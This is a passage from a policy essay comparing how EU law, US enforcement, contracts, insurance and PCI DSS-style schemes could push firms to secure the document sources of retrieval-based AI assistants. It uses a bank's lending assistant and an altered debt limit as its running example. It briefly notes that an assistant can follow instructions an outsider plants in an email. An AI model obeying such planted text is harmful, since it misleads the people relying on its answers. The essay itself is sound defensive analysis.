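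An engineer could not build a test from this wording alone. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the requirements vague and expects technical standards to specify them. The amendments also let some systems satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. That law requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised, which is close to requiring hash checks. But it covers products on the market, so it wouldn't apply to an assistant the bank built only for itself.

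Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If the credit feed counts as a service, the bank could use this agreement to demand version numbers and signed deliveries. The article exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. Authorities can fine firms that break this duty now that the European Union has amended the penalties article.

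### Dates, updates and fines

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is partly because the standards that would supply the missing detail were behind schedule.

The transitional rule matters more for retrieval. A system already in service on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the bank launches its assistant before December 2027 and then only adds documents, it could argue that the Act's high-risk duties never apply. Connecting applicants' mailboxes might count as a significant change. Adding an admission check might too, which gives the bank a reason to leave a weak design alone. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a European benefits agency, would have to comply by 2 August 2030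 even if their design hadn't changed.

Later changes to the corpus cause a similar problem. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose. Paul and Nandy give the invented example of a credit chatbot whose operator rebuilds its index three weeks after assessment. Its rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%, but nobody reassesses the chatbot because the model is the same. They propose comparing the corpus's hash with the one recorded at the assessment and rerunning the tests if the two differ. Testing after every edit would be excessive for a corpus that changes hourly. A bank could instead rerun a short set of questions each night and a full set after any change to a lending limit.

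According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a breach of that article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large companies the higher figure is the limit, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The problem is therefore detection and proof rather than the size of *S*, because an authority would first have to discover an altered lending rule and then show that vague wording prohibited the weakness that let it in.

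### Data protection, NIS2 and DORA

Three other European regimes already apply, and they cover some things that the AI Act misses.

| Law | Which firms | What triggers it | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any firm handling personal data within its scope | Unlawful or insecure processing | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaching the basic principles; €10 million or 2% for most security failures |
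| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | Inadequate security measures or failure to report a significant incident | National maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% for essential firms, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms | Inadequate management of technology risk, including suppliers | Penalties set by each country; daily payments for critical suppliers that don't cooperate with their overseer |

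Under the GDPR, an authority can act even if no data has been stolen. If the assistant shows one applicant's file to the wrong loan officer, the bank may already have broken its security duties. Unauthorised alteration of personal data is also a breach, so the law covers changing an applicant's recorded income as well as stealing it. The debt limit is not personal data, so altering it is not in itself such a breach. If the altered limit led to an inaccurate assessment of a person, an authority could act on that assessment, but it would have to trace the error back to the limit.

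Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves these duties in place. For retrieval, Osborne Clarke (2025) recommended checking sources before use, strictly controlling access, using retrieval filters and keeping logs to a minimum. The advice on logs is another reason to log identifiers and hashes instead of full text.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers documents more directly. It protects the authenticity and integrity of stored data, whether or not the data is personal. If an energy company's assistant answers engineers' questions from a maintenance manual, a forged page in that manual is a security failure under NIS2. The directive also requires senior managers to approve and oversee the firm's security measures, and they can be liable for failures. NIS2 is again harder to apply to a false page on an outside website, because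 nobody has compromised the company's own data. The Commission has proposed amendments to NIS2 and the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

For the bank, DORA (the Digital Operational Resilience Act) replaces NIS2's security rules. It has applied since January 2025. Its rules suit retrieval well, although they never mention it. Firms must identify their information assets, which DORA defines broadly as collections of information worth protecting. A library of lending rules is clearly one. DORA's definition of technology services includes data services, so the credit feed probably qualifies. In that case, the bank's contract with the publisher must cover the integrity and authenticity of the data. If the feed supports a critical function, the bank must also have rights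 of access, inspection and audit.

DORA has no specific check for retrieval indexes, so a supervisor could inspect a bank's servers without asking what its AI assistant retrieves. Still, of the laws compared here, DORA gives firms the clearest reason to demand evidence from the owners of their sources. To cover retrieval, a supervisor would only need to request the assistant's source inventory along with the list of technology suppliers that banks must already keep.

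### Misleading security claims in the United States

Darapaneni and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC cannot enforce this ban against banks, but it could act against a software company for a false claim about an assistant it sells, such as advertising that "deleted documents are gone immediately" while their text stays in the index.

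The first sanction is usually an order rather than a fine. The FTC accused the web host GoDaddy of failing to secure its service and misleading customers about it. The settlement, finalised in 2025, required GoDaddy to run a full security programme and have it independently assessed every two years. Such orders commonly last 20 years, and breaking one can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation.

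A precise standard would help the FTC. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without defining it. An order to remove deleted passages from the index within 24 hours would avoid that problem. However, a company that promises nothing specific is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC can also treat poor security as unfair, but it must then show substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

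Companies can mislead investors as well as customers about security. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 over its public statements about security, but it lost most of the case in 2024 and dropped the rest in 2025, so the case will not lead many firms to check their retrieval indexes.

### Contracts, insurance and platform rules

A contract can be far more precise than a statute. The bank could require the supplier of its assistant to warrant that the software withholds any passage that lacks a permission label, removes deleted documents from search within an hour and identifies every passage used in an answer. The bank could test all three before paying. A promise to follow "industry-standard security" would be much less useful, since no industry standard for retrieval exists.

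Most suppliers cap their liability, often at a year's fees. If the bank pays €60,000 a year and an altered rule costs it €500,000, it may recover about an eighth of the loss. The right to end the contract puts more pressure on the supplier if the bank can take its documents and provenance records elsewhere. Neither remedy helps the refused applicant, who has no contract with the supplier and may never learn of the error. Small customers also have to accept most of the supplier's terms unchanged.

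Insurers can ask about a firm's security before they sell cover. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also ask whether outsiders can put text into a firm's retrieval index. So far it would have little claims history to help it set a premium based on the answer, and some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

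Platforms can impose the fastest sanction because they can cut off access. Under rules Google introduced in 2019, many apps that store users' Gmail data on their own servers must pass an independent security assessment. An app that fails loses its access, so a retrieval product that depends on Gmail has a strong reason to pass. But the assessment covers how well the app protects the mail, and an app that passes can still follow an instruction that an outsider planted in an email.

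A platform may have motives besides security. In 2025 Salesforce restricted outside software from keeping long-term copies or indexes of messages from Slack, its workplace chat service. This leaves fewer places from which a deleted message can leak, but it also disadvantaged companies whose search products compete with Salesforce's.

### How the card companies enforce PCI DSS

The best-known private security standard with real penalties is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Card companies published the first version in 2004, and in 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain it. The standard applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data.

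The council writes the standard and approves assessors, but the standard is enforced through contracts. Visa has rules for the banks that handle merchants' card payments, and each bank passes those rules on to its merchants. The largest merchants need a detailed yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside assessor, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Many merchants also need a quarterly scan of their internet-facing systems.

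Penalties pass along the same chain. After a breach at the retailer Genesco, Visa charged two banks about $13 million. The banks recovered the money from Genesco under their contracts, and Genesco sued Visa to get it back. Insurance may not cover such charges. In 2016 a court held that the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's could not claim about $1.9 million in charges under its cyber policy, because it had accepted the liability by contract.

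The most severe sanction is exclusion. In 2005 Visa and American Express said they would stop letting CardSystems Solutions process their payments, after a breach that exposed up to 40 million cards. Its owners sold the company within months. A shop that can't accept cards may go out of business, so *S* is very large even without a fine.

Evidence that PCI DSS prevents breaches is weaker than its strong sanctions might suggest. Verizon, which both assesses firms and investigates breaches, reported that none of the breached businesses it examined was fully compliant at the time. But its 2020 *Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed stayed fully compliant all year. If nearly three-quarters of all firms fall short somewhere, most breached firms will too, whether or not the missing control caused the breach. Investigators also search a breached firm much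 more thoroughly than a routine assessor would, so they are more likely to find lapses.

To test the checking process, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a shopping website with 35 vulnerabilities and had six commercial PCI scanners examine it (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2019). None of the scanners fully followed the council's guidelines, and some certified the site while it still had serious flaws. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one disqualifying violation on 86% of them. The study covered only websites and external scans, so it does not show that full assessments are equally poor.

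### What retrieval sources lack

| Feature | Payment cards | Retrieval sources |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Mainly card numbers and related data, in a known format | Any text, including text that anyone may publish |
| Who wrote the rules | A council set up by five card companies | Nobody with comparable authority |
| Who checks | Assessors whom the council approves | General security and AI auditors |
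| How penalties reach a firm | A chain of contracts from card company to bank to merchant | Separate contracts, each with its own terms |
| Who bears the first loss | Often the banks, which replace cards and refund fraud | Often the person who got the wrong answer |
| Who can exclude a firm | The card companies | No one across all sources |

The last two rows make the most difference. Banks lose money when a shop leaks card numbers, so they have a reason to find out who leaked them and a contract for recovering the cost. When a lending assistant uses a false rule, applicants bear the loss, but they don't know about each other and have no network to act for them.

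Model suppliers would have difficulty playing the central role in enforcement. They could refuse to serve firms that fail an assessment, but they would lose paying customers, and they see prompts rather than approval records. Firms can also do without them. RTR hosts its chatbot's language model, embedding model and documents on its own server, using models that anyone can download, so no supplier could switch that system off.

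Source owners can enforce standards more easily, but only for the data they control. The publisher of a legal or credit database could license it only to systems that respect permissions and remove withdrawn records, and could end the licence of a firm that didn't comply. The publisher has reason to do this because it doesn't want unauthorised copies or outdated versions circulating under its name. Mail and document platforms could set similar conditions for the material they hold. No scheme would cover the firm's own lending rules, so supervisors and large customers would still have to ask about those.

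Card data is also an easier subject for a standard, because a firm can avoid much of the work PCI DSS requires by not storing card numbers, for instance by letting a payment company handle them. A retrieval system needs documents, so the nearest equivalent is to connect fewer sources. A standard could encourage this by waiving the requirements for mail and web content when an assistant can't reach either.

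### Small firms and paper compliance

Audit fees are a much greater burden on small firms. If the bank and a credit broker with eight employees both need a yearly audit that costs €15,000, the fee is negligible for the bank but equals 3% of the broker's €500,000 turnover.

The AI Act reduces paperwork and fines for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified documentation form, which assessors must accept, and the amendments extend this to slightly larger companies. For all these firms, the maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. If the broker broke Article 15, its maximum fine would be €15,000 (3% of its turnover) instead of €15 million. The required level of protection stays the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time.

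Automation may cut the cost of compliance more than a shorter form does. Paul and Nandy turned the Act's requirements into 43 automatic checks and tested them on two corporate systems, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a content generator. The checks reproduced all the findings of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour. However, two systems are a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own framework. If further tests show similar savings, they would strengthen the case for having suppliers build the checks into the software that small firms buy.

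Automatic checks can also become a formality. Critics of PCI DSS have long complained that firms work towards the yearly assessment and then relax, and Verizon's figures support them. A retrieval standard could produce the same behaviour. For example, firms might update their source inventories only once a year. Planting test documents without warning would make that harder, as would randomly inspecting a few firms that have only assessed themselves.

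Severe penalties can also discourage honesty. Complete retrieval logs could become evidence against the bank that keeps them, so a bank may prefer to log nothing and say that it found no failures. A regulator or a large customer could reverse that incentive by treating a missing log as a failure in itself and reducing the penalty for a firm that reports a bad document promptly, withdraws it and contacts the people affected. The bank would then have a reason to look for the altered debt limit before an applicant's lawyer found it.
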